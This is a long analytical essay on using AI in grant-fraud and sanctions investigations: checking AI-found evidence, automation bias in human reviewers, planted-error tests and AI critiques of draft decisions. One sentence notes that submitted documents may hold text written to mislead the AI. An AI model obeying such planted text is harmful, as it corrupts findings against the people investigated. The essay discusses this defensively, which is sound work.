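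Norway's Council on Ethics, an independent body that advises on the same fund, does work that is closer to a sanctions investigation. Until November 2025 it recommended which companies the fund should exclude for serious misconduct. Interim rules have suspended that power, and the council now sends risk assessments to Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund.

The Council on Ethics investigates working conditions by inspecting factories, interviewing employees and reviewing documents, and it has found that companies with good guidelines don't always follow them. A language model that read only the guidelines would miss this. The Council also used published lists of companies with business in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It found the lists useful, but in some cases it could not verify that a company had the activities listed.

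### Checking applicants' foreign ties

Some US agencies now use AI to look for links between researchers and foreign governments. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by Nextgov/FCW, describes a tool at the Department of Transportation. After a research grant is shortlisted, the tool searches for direct links between the lead researcher and the Chinese Communist Party's leadership or Russian oligarchs. Neil Chaudhry, the department's senior adviser for AI, said the checks concern questionable sources of money, not skin colour or nationality. He did not name the vendor or the model or say how many grants the department had checked, and the department's latest public inventory of AI uses did not list the tool.

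Chaudhry gave the example of a company whose Silicon Valley investor gets its money from a fund in Malaysia or the Middle East that belongs to a Chinese bank. To trace the company to the bank, an AI has to get three links right. If it gets each link right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time. An investigator should therefore have a document for each link, with a date, because an investor may have sold its stake years ago.

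The Pentagon plans similar checks. Defense News' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had too few staff to oversee more than 27,000 research awards. In January 2026 the department ordered its AI office to identify tools for automated vetting. It also ordered a review of selected research projects, including some that a US House committee had flagged partly with AI.

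The committee's report contained at least two errors. It named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no US authors or federal funding. It also treated a transistor paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, but the paper only cited work that the US military had funded. The committee declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether the AI or the committee's staff made the errors. Anyone who read the funding statements closely could have caught them.

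People made similar mistakes before AI did. Under the China Initiative, a US programme that prosecuted alleged economic espionage, about 30% of the 77 cases involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or funding did not exist. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Defense News that investigators had confused co-authorship with direct contact and treated old ties as current ones. An AI that relies on the same publication and affiliation records could repeat these mistakes across thousands of researchers.

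Missing records are a separate problem. In the inspector general's sample, about 80% of the Air Force's funding transactions lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. No search of those files could have shown whether the researchers had such relationships. The remedy is to ask the universities for the documents.

Simple list checks are a better place to start, because software can easily compare names with a list and an official can quickly check each match. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reports that US universities disclosed $27.6 million from entities on government watch lists in about half a year, and that nobody had been comparing the donors with those lists. The State Department has warned 187 universities that grant-making agencies will check for such money.

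### Checking what the search found

Error rates vary with the model, the sources and the question, so one tool's rate, such as the 26–36% for clinical documentation, is a poor guide to another's. Neither the Norwegian manager's account nor Chaudhry's remarks include a rate for their tools. The fund can estimate its own tool's rate by checking, say, 200 factual claims from AI-written drafts against the passages they cite. If six claims lack support, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%.

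Even if only 3% of claims are unsupported, spot checks are not enough. At that rate, a case file with 40 claims would have about a 70% chance of including at least one unsupported claim. At five minutes per claim, a person could check all 40 in under three and a half hours, which is a small part of the cost of a case. The fund can use its measured rate of unsupported claims to compare tools, but a person should still check every claim that reaches the decision-maker.

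A language model can invent a source with a convincing title, date and reference number. This is the easiest error to catch, because the investigator only has to try to open the source. If the institute's server contains no document with the number cited, software can reject the claim automatically. For web pages, the investigator should save a copy on the day of the check, since a page that disappears later will look invented.

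It takes longer to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim. The transistor paper existed, and it did mention research funded by the US military. The investigator has to read enough of the text around the passage to answer a narrow question, such as "Does this state that the Pentagon paid for this project?" Software that matches quotations doesn't help with this, because every quoted word may be correct. Reviewers can also become careless about this check when most citations are correct.

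Mistaking one person for another is a particular danger when the AI searches for people by name. Different Chinese names can look identical in Latin letters, and many people share the same name. Suppose 2,000 people have the same romanised name as an applicant. If their birth years are spread evenly over 40 years, matching the birth year still leaves about 50 people. The investigator needs an identifier that belongs to one person, such as a researcher ID, or several independent details that agree, such as an employer, a co-author and a field. A search can also miss some of a person's work if they publish under two spellings and the AI searches for only one. For companies, the registration number is safer than the name.

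Several news reports may all go back to one source. The Norwegian manager's statement about its AI screening appeared in its annual report, in a Reuters story and in TradeArabia. Both news reports quote the annual report, so an AI would be wrong to count these as three sources. The Council on Ethics has noticed something similar in its own monitoring, where news and reports now reach its systems more easily, but it isn't clear that the underlying information is any better.

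Counting copies of a report as separate evidence can badly distort a case. Suppose an allegation starts with odds of 1 to 99, and one credible news report multiplies them by four. The probability rises from 1% to about 4%. If the investigator treats five copies of the report as independent and multiplies the odds by four for each copy, the probability reaches 91%. The investigator can avoid this error by tracing each report to its origin, such as a court record or a named witness, and counting the origins.

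A mistranslation can make someone under suspicion appear to have been convicted. In French, a person who is *mis en examen* is under formal investigation by a judge, so translating the phrase as "found guilty" or even "put on trial" is wrong. A missed "not" can reverse the meaning of an email. AI translation is good enough for finding documents, but a qualified translator should check every passage the case depends on, working from the original page. For less important passages, asking a second model is a cheaper check, though both models may make the same mistake. Checking translations matters most in searches like the Norwegian one, where the only report of a problem may be in a small local newspaper.

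Forged documents are the hardest to catch from the text alone, because a good forgery contains what a real document would. The Council on Ethics expects AI to make information easier to gather but also easier to manipulate, so it considers verification more important than before. Documents that applicants and respondents submit may also contain text written to mislead the AI.

In the invoice case, the investigator should ask the supplier whether it issued the three invoices, using contact details from an official company register and not from the invoices. The supplier may have helped with the fraud, so the investigator should also check bank records to see whether the institute paid, and ask the manufacturer whether it ever made equipment with those serial numbers. The former employee's documents need the same checks, because someone with a grudge can forge an email.

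## Keeping human reviewers independent of the AI

An investigator can catch an AI's mistakes only by checking the evidence properly, for example by opening the original invoices and phoning the supplier, and being prepared to disagree with the AI. Suppose the hypothetical fund has an AI prepare 1,000 case files a year, each with a proposed finding on a cost claim, and an official must approve or change each finding. An official who approves nearly every finding without reading the file provides no protection against the AI's errors. Here, a positive is an AI error, so a false negative is an error the official misses, and a false positive is a correct finding the official wrongly changes.

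### How review becomes a formality

Automation bias can develop even in a careful person. An official who has read 200 correct files has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may start to skim. Anchoring, a related problem, keeps someone's estimate too close to a number they have already seen. If the AI proposes a three-year debarment, the official may consider two years or four but never a letter of reprimand. Officials may also follow the AI mainly when it confirms what they already believe, for example that small foreign institutes are careless with money.

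Many officials also have little to gain from disagreeing. Suppose the fund blames an official five times as heavily for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. If *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, the expected blame is 5(1 − *p*) for overruling it and *p* for following it. Overruling is safer for the official only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. An official who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be wrong would therefore protect themselves by approving its finding.

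Each of these problems can leave signs in the fund's records, but the signs can also have innocent explanations.

| Problem | Possible sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Near-total agreement with the AI | The AI made very few errors |
| Anchoring | Penalties close to the AI's proposal | The proposal followed a fixed guideline |
| Following advice that fits a prior belief | Officials overrule the AI much more often for some groups of grantees | The AI is less accurate for those groups |
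| Time pressure | Approvals within seconds, or fewer changes when the backlog is long | The files were simple, or the official read them on paper |
| No credit for disagreeing | Few changes, where a change needs a form and a manager's signature but an approval needs one click | Few findings needed changing |

An official can review files independently and still agree with the AI on nearly all of them. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of files, and an official catches 60% of the errors and never changes a correct finding. The official then agrees with the AI on 97% of files. Agreement on every file is a stronger sign of a problem, if there are enough files. This official would have about a 22% chance of changing nothing in 50 files, but only about a 0.2% chance in 200.

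Approval times can reveal when an official hasn't checked a file. Checking a file with 40 factual claims takes hours, so an official who approved one 40 seconds after opening it almost certainly didn't check the claims. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that the official did check them, because they may have left the file open while doing other work.

Anchoring is hard to see in ordinary records, but the fund can measure it with a closed case. It can give two groups of officials the same evidence, telling one group that the AI proposes two years' debarment and the other that it proposes four. If the groups choose 2.4 and 3.6 years on average, the two-year difference in the proposals has produced a 1.2-year difference in the penalties.

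### What a risk score does to decisions

The best-known experiments used statistical risk scores far simpler than current AI. They are outdated as evidence of what AI can do, but still useful for understanding how people respond to a score.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes only people's estimates of risk or also how much weight they give to risk. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online platform. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Within each setting, half the participants saw a score for the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the borrower would default. The score came without a recommendation.

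Three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, and the others estimated the risk for 40. The researchers gave these tasks to different participants because asking people to estimate a risk would itself have drawn their attention to it. The loan results were striking:

| Loan applications | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate of the default risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
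| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejection at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

The score made participants' estimates lower and more accurate, which should have led to fewer rejections. But it also made them more cautious at every level of risk, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a simulation, the rejection rate would have been 14.9% if only the estimates had changed. With the added caution, it was 23.2%.

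In the pretrial setting, seeing the risk score made people more lenient towards defendants they thought low-risk and harsher towards those they thought high-risk. Green and Chen estimate that this shift widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Participants didn't seem to notice the change, and those who had seen scores even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

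A fund that puts a fraud score beside every cost claim might make its officials stricter, even if most of the scores are reassuring and nobody decided on a stricter policy. This differs from automation bias because it can happen without anyone accepting a wrong answer. Measuring how often officials agree with the score would not reveal the change. The fund would have to compare decisions on similar claims with and without the score.

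The participants were laypeople who spent about 19 minutes on the task, and trained officials might behave differently. But professional experience is not reliable protection. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one.

Other experiments looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions and did not find it. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. However, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* also found racial bias in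 people's responses to risk scores. Officials who are capable of rejecting AI advice can therefore still reject it more readily for some groups than for others.

### People who reject the AI's advice

People often reject correct advice. Research that Green and Chen review found that judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates were much higher than expected. Some judges disliked the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them. The junior lawyers in the opioid document review also rejected many of the AI's correct finds. Telling officials to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice.

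The score itself can also affect how much attention people pay to it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If the fund's officials do the same, an average agreement rate will hide the greater influence of extreme scores. The fund should look separately at the files with the highest and lowest scores, where officials are most likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

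*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) provides some of the most encouraging evidence, from a US hotline for reports of child abuse. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. A plausible reason is that they also had information from the call. An official who sees only the AI's summary has no such information to check it against.

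### Experiments with language models

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge a language model's answers. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. In the first experiment, 192 participants answered hard two-choice questions and could discuss each one with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers.

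Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. This can easily happen when the AI is usually right. If reading both sides raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on the 25% of questions the model got wrong, a loss of 3 points on the other 75% would cancel the gain. If the model were right 95% of the time, a loss of about half a point on the questions it got right would cancel the same 9-point gain on the rest. The fund might still accept that trade in a debarment case, where believing a false accusation can do more harm than doubting a true one.

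In the second experiment, participants searched the web to check long answers from GPT-4, and one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for a fund that relies on telling officials to "do some checking", because people who start from the AI's answer may mostly find evidence that seems to support it.

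Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment whose results had been more encouraging about people working with a model. They concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Still, an official can get information that isn't in the files, for example by asking the supplier whether it issued an invoice. That will probably remain useful for longer than trying to reason better than the model about the same documents.

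### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. He cites evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules require. The rules nevertheless reassure the public and the agency, so the agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the official who approved the result rather than on those who built or bought the system. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and submit that case to public review.

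Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system can shift attention, confidence and responsibility while a person remains formally in charge. Ji also thinks debates about oversight focus too much on the official and too little on the person affected by the decision.

One reply is that oversight fails because institutions design it badly. Gaube and colleagues accept that human overseers miss errors and can add errors and biases of their own. In their framework, catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether they can act on it effectively. An institution can work on all three, for example by linking each claim to its source and letting the official stop a case.

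Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs, while others monitor results over many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. This answers part of Green's objection. An official who reads one file at a time can hardly notice that the AI misreads invoices in one language, but someone who compares 500 files might. However, Gaube and colleagues do not test whether institutions that adopt their framework let fewer errors through.

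The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an institution can show that its own reviewers catch errors. The hotline shows that some reviewers can catch them, but the experiments with language models show that an institution shouldn't assume its own will. I think Green is right about the burden of proof. Until the fund has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch, it should not use their presence to justify accepting a less accurate AI.

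### Comparing the remedies

In a blind first judgement, the official reads the evidence and records a conclusion before seeing the AI's. The system locks the official's conclusion, then shows the AI's. Officials may then change their own conclusion but have to give a reason, and the fund keeps both versions.

The clinical evidence on separate judging gives little reason to expect more accurate decisions when the official judges before seeing the AI's answer. The better argument for this order is that it lets the fund learn how well officials judge when to switch to the AI's answer. Suppose the official and the AI initially disagree on 30 of 200 yes-or-no questions. The official then switches to the AI's answer on 20 and keeps their own on 10. A later check finds that the AI was right on 12 of the 20 and the official on 7 of the 10. By choosing when to switch, the official got 19 of the 30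 right, four more than they would have got by always following the AI or by never following it.

Officials can't make a blind judgement if they have already asked another AI. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in Britain for *Fault Lines*. Several were worried about unsafe use of tools such as ChatGPT in local councils, and some said that staff used them secretly and entered internal case notes. The fund should give officials an approved tool for tasks such as translation, so that they have less reason to use a private one, and should log its use.

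Showing evidence without a recommendation takes less work, because the official doesn't have to judge the case twice, and in the fact-checking experiment it barely reduced accuracy on uncertain cases. But a risk score can influence the official even without the words "suspend this grantee". The scores in Green and Chen's experiment came without recommendations and still changed people's decisions. The fund should therefore hide the score too, at least until the official has recorded a view.

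Requiring officials to read the original documents can catch errors that a summary hides. The form could ask for a detail found only in the original, such as the name of the person who signed the delivery note, because a ticked box saying "I have read the documents" proves little. Since web research raised confidence in wrong answers, officials should read the key originals before the AI's account of them, and look for evidence against the AI's finding.

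A second blind reviewer sees neither the AI's conclusion nor the first reviewer's. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of errors, both miss 16%, so 8 of 50 errors get through instead of 20. But assuming independence is too optimistic. Suppose no reviewer can detect 20% of the errors, such as very good forgeries, and each reviewer misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40% in total, but both miss 25%, so 12 or 13 errors get through. A second reviewer nearly doubles the reviewing time, so the fund might use one only for proposed debarments and a random sample of other cases.

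The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found automation bias is worse under heavy mental load, and the rushed participants in the test-grading workshops found their checks ineffective. The fund can set a limit from its own measurements. If a proper review takes 40 minutes and an official has six hours a day for reviewing, the limit is nine files a day. At 30 files a day, each would get only 12 minutes, and the manager would have to hire more reviewers, send them fewer files or acknowledge that they are only checking samples.

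For most files, I would hide the scores, require reviewers to read a few originals and limit their caseloads, because these measures take relatively little effort. Blind first judgements are worth the extra effort in serious cases and in a random sample of routine ones. The fund also needs to test whether the review works, because none of these measures shows that by itself.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

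In a planted-error test, someone outside the review team puts known errors into some files and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the fund plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 12, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

If the AI makes errors in 50 of 1,000 files and the reviewers catch 60% of them, about 20 get through. Given the confidence interval for the catch rate, the number could be from about 10 to 32. If the reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, that interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

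The test should also count correct findings that reviewers wrongly change. If they change 2% of the 950 correct files, they add 19 errors, and the total after review is 39, not much better than the AI's original 50. At just over 3%, they would add about as many errors as they correct. The added errors may be less harmful, for example if reviewers mostly clear grantees whom the AI had correctly accused, but the fund should know about them.

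A single catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. The 12 catches might look like this:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong date or amount | 8 | 8 |
| Real quotation that doesn't support the claim | 6 | 3 |
| Missing document that helps the grantee | 6 | 1 |

These reviewers proofread well but often miss omissions. If all 50 of the AI's real errors were missing documents, about 42 would get through, not 20. The fund should therefore plant errors in roughly the same proportions as its AI makes them. It can estimate those proportions by having experts check a sample of files in depth. The separate catch rates are rough because there were so few errors of each kind, but catching only one omission in six is reason enough to examine how reviewers search for missing evidence.

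Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. If half the files in a test contain an error, reviewers will soon notice and become unusually alert. Planting 20 errors at a rate of 5% takes 400 files, which the fund could spread over several months. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which files are involved. Copies of closed cases are the safest material. If the fund uses current files, someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct each one before a decision goes out.

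The fund can also use the results to give officials credit for disagreeing with the AI. It knows immediately when an official has correctly overruled a planted error, whereas in a real case it may take years to find out whether the official was right, if anyone ever does. The fund should be careful about tying pay to the number of errors officials catch, though, because they could raise their score by changing every doubtful finding, including correct ones.

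### What would show that a tool is only "advisory"

The US labour department's Employment and Training Administration uses an AI tool to review grant documents. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that the tool looks for anomalies, delays and compliance problems, and produces quarterly performance reports that are compared with the original award requirements. A document FedScoop obtained through a public records request calls all the tool's findings "advisory" and says that decisions "remain fully in human hands". Russell Vought, the White House budget director, similarly told Congress that AI for checking whether grants fit the administration's agenda would not replace agency officials.

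The labour department's statement may accurately describe who has the authority to decide, but it doesn't establish how much the tool influences those decisions. The department could measure this by hiding the tool's findings for a random half of the grants the tool flags. Suppose the tool flags 400 grants, and staff act on 60 of the 200 whose findings they see but only 20 of the 200 whose findings are hidden. The tool would then account for about 40 of the 60 actions.

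Strong influence is not necessarily bad. If an independent check finds that most of the additional actions were justified, staff are using the tool well, but if many were unjustified, staff are probably deferring to it. Planting errors in the tool's findings would show more directly whether staff reject findings when they should. The department could also publish how often staff depart from the findings and why, and how long they spend on each grant.

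It would also have to look at the grants the tool does not flag. The same document says the tool helps staff "focus on areas that may need further attention". If staff read only those areas, the tool's flags in practice determine what goes unread.

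## Using AI to check the human decision-makers

An official who catches every error an AI makes can still decide a case badly. People treat similar cases differently, settle on a theory of guilt too early, get tired, favour those they know and give reasons that the evidence doesn't support. An AI can look for signs of these weaknesses in an official's draft decision before it is final. Here, a positive is a real flaw in the draft, so a false positive is an objection to a sound draft.

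### How often people disagree or get it wrong

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same papers. They reached different decisions on about 25% of them, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). This disagreement is worse than it sounds, because such conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, each rejected half of those the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers.

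Grant panels have similar trouble. The Swedish panels that scored the same fellowship proposals agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.62. Reviewers also notice different things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% for *Nature* journals and 39% for a conference, about the same overlap as between two human reviewers. Reviewers can also miss the same flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted.

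Court records give an idea of how often decisions lack the evidence they need. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled for the creditor by default. Of these, 4% had major defects, such as missing essential documents, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before the court ruled. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

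The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes. As in the World Bank's uncontested cases, there is often nobody to point out a mistake, because debtors respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases.

Fatigue and favouritism are hard to see in one decision but may show up across many. The hypothetical fund could check whether an official's drafts contain more errors at the end of a long day, or whether grantees with ties to an official get lighter penalties than others in similar cases. A single file can contain signs that an official settled early on a theory of guilt, for example if the draft never mentions a document that suggests innocence.

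### Disagreement between the World Bank's two tiers

The World Bank's *Sanctions Board Law Digest 2023* compares the Board's decisions with the first-tier officers' recommendations for fiscal years 2008 to 2022. The Board imposed the recommended sanction on only 14% of the respondents who contested their cases. It imposed a lighter sanction on 49%, a heavier one on 23% and none on the remaining 14%.

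The first-tier officer wasn't necessarily wrong about the other six. The Board's fresh review includes at least one more round of written arguments and often a hearing, so it may rest on evidence the officer never saw. The Board also takes into account the time a respondent has already spent suspended. If the officer recommends three years and the Board imposes two years and two months after a ten-month suspension, the Board's sanction is shorter, but both may have wanted the same total exclusion.

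The contested cases are also a selected group. Mayer Brown puts the average appeal rate at 21% for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, and respondents with good arguments or a lot to lose are probably more likely to appeal. The Board's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would have decided the uncontested cases.

Even when the Board clears a respondent, the officer may not have made a mistake. The World Bank says such outcomes are often findings that the evidence was insufficient on certain key points, not exonerations. In one recent decision, the Board found that liability for a corrupt scheme could not extend to the accused company. Two careful people with identical evidence could also choose sanctions of two and three years, both within the range the rules allow. Agreement between the tiers does not prove that a decision was correct either.

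First-tier officers sometimes change their recommendations after hearing from a respondent. According to World Bank figures up to fiscal 2025, the officer lowered the recommended sanction in response to 40 of 195 written explanations and withdrew the case in response to four, or 23% in total. Respondents with something useful to say were probably more likely to write, but some of the 446 who sent no explanation may also have had a good argument.

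### Comparing a draft penalty with past decisions

In fiscal 2025, seven respondents received uncontested World Bank debarments for fraud alone, with minimum lengths ranging from 18 months to three years and four months. That range doesn't show unequal treatment, because one firm may have forged a single certificate and another a dozen. An institution has to compare cases on the factors that should matter under its rules.

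The official first writes down the factors behind the draft penalty. In one World Bank case, the first-tier officer took into account two types of misconduct and a repeated pattern of corruption, and found no mitigating factors. The AI extracts the same factors from past decisions, quoting the passage for each, and finds the cases that share most of them. It should match cases on these factors rather than on overall wording, which might pair two cases only because both involve laboratory equipment. Someone then opens the matched decisions to check that the AI read them correctly.

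Suppose the fund concludes that the research institute's director knowingly submitted the false invoices. The institute has since repaid the $60,000, and an official drafts a four-year debarment. The AI finds three earlier cases:

| | Draft | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount falsely claimed | $60,000 | $55,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Director knew | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only a bookkeeper |
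| Earlier false claims | No | No | Yes, two | No |
| Destroyed evidence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repaid the money | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Debarment | 4 years (proposed) | 3 years | 4 years | 18 months |

The draft proposes the same penalty as in Case B, although the institute made no earlier false claims and destroyed no evidence. Case A is closer, and the grantee there got three years without repaying anything. The main difference in Case C is that the director didn't know. If the earlier decisions were sound, the institute should get more than 18 months but probably less than three years.

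The AI should present this as a question for the official: what makes this case as serious as Case B? If there is a good answer, such as a risk to patients from the missing equipment, the official can add it to the reasons. If not, the official should shorten the debarment. The average of the three earlier penalties, two years and ten months, is no guide because it includes extra time for evidence that somebody else destroyed.

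A missing factor or a change in the rules can make the comparison misleading. If the grantee in Case A had already spent a year under suspension, its total exclusion was four years, which makes the draft look less severe. According to Mayer Brown, the World Bank's revised sanctioning guidelines give more weight to a firm's credible efforts to reform, so an older decision may have given those efforts too little credit by current standards.

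Past penalties, like past grant scores, may also be biased, and if so, comparing new drafts with them would help preserve the bias. Worledge and colleagues had law students judge each case again rather than treat the court's past rulings as correct. Each requirement received three independent judgements, and the majority decided. They also changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and found that this made no meaningful difference to their AI's accuracy.

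The fund could have people rejudge a sample of old cases without seeing the original penalties, the names or the countries. Comparing the new penalties with the originals can help uncover bias, for example if foreign institutes regularly received longer debarments than domestic ones in cases with the same factors. Without such a check, the AI can show at most that a draft decision departs from past practice, which may have been wrong.

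### Checking the reasons against the file

An AI can check whether each reason stated in the draft has support. It splits the reasons into single claims, finds the passage that each claim cites and labels the claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The official rereads the passages cited for all partly supported and unsupported claims, and for a few supported ones in case the AI overstated the support. If the draft mentions "repeated warnings" from the accountant and the file contains only one, the official has to correct the sentence and consider whether the finding still stands.

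To find evidence that the draft ignores, the AI sorts the documents from the two-way search by the element of the allegation they concern. It then lists those the draft never mentions, with documents that weaken the finding at the top. If the draft concludes that the equipment never arrived, but the file contains a repair record for it, the official has to open the record and address it in the reasons.

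The Los Angeles study tested a tool of this kind, though it checked creditors' paperwork rather than a judge's draft. It compared each case with seven legal requirements, gave a recommendation on each and highlighted the supporting quotation or table in the original file. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review cases. With the tool, they were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%.

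The students had more time than the court's staff, so the researchers consider this a conservative test. However, a file usually either contains a signed declaration or doesn't, whereas what a director knew has to be inferred, so the fund should expect less help with questions about knowledge. It should still copy the use of quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced this reliance.

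### Arguing the respondent's side

In a third kind of check, the AI argues for the respondent. It receives the evidence and the draft, and writes the best case for a different finding or a lighter penalty. It ties each argument to a document or labels it as speculation, and the official answers each argument in writing. This can help when a respondent stays silent, but a respondent who replies may know things that aren't in the file.

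*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people assigned to play devil's advocate struggle to argue points they don't believe. It also describes an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under the right conditions. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports limited effects when the model's main goal was to challenge the majority. The two papers may be describing the same experiment.

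In another experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member felt less isolated when the AI also disagreed with the others. That could matter on a sanctions panel where one member doubts a senior colleague's view. But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and some juniors doubted it was worth the mental effort.

A more serious objection is that a fluent critic can talk people out of a right answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. After reading a language model's counterarguments, 32% reversed their judgement in one version and 37% in the other. These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the reversals weren't necessarily mistakes. Human counterarguments might also have worked just as well. But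 the participants changed their minds in response to arguments alone, without learning any new facts.

An AI critic that persuades officials regardless of merit could create many errors if the officials are usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 draft findings are correct. If the AI persuades officials to reverse 30% of the correct findings and 30% of the wrong ones, it corrects three errors and creates 27. To reduce errors overall in this example, it would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong finding as a correct one.

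People have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, participants moved towards the model's initial answer less often when it was wrong. Some got useful information by questioning the model, and its arguments sometimes supported the right answer. Even so, participants who had the model's help did worse than the model alone. The fund should therefore let officials reverse a finding only because of a specific document or gap in the evidence that they have checked, not because the AI's argument sounds convincing.

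### What AI feedback changed for reviewers

The largest experiment in which AI commented on people's reasoning took place at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews for possible feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or trivial ones and a fifth formatted the rest. Automatic tests then blocked unsuitable feedback. The system never saw the reviewer's scores, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

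In the end 18,946 reviews received feedback. Most of the other selected reviews were good enough not to need any.

| | With feedback | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews updated | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The acceptance row compares papers that had at least one review selected for feedback with papers that had none. Neither the difference in acceptance nor the difference in average score changes was statistically significant.

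The researchers estimated, using a language model, that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. Reviewers who updated their reviews added 80 words on average. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback.

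The feedback improved many reviewers' explanations without much effect on their verdicts. This is unsurprising, because the system was designed only to improve points that reviewers had already made. It also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, since it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the paper. A sanctions body that made its AI critic equally cautious would get few false objections but might miss the most important omissions. Clearer reasons are still useful, because a respondent can answer a specific accusation more easily than a vague one.

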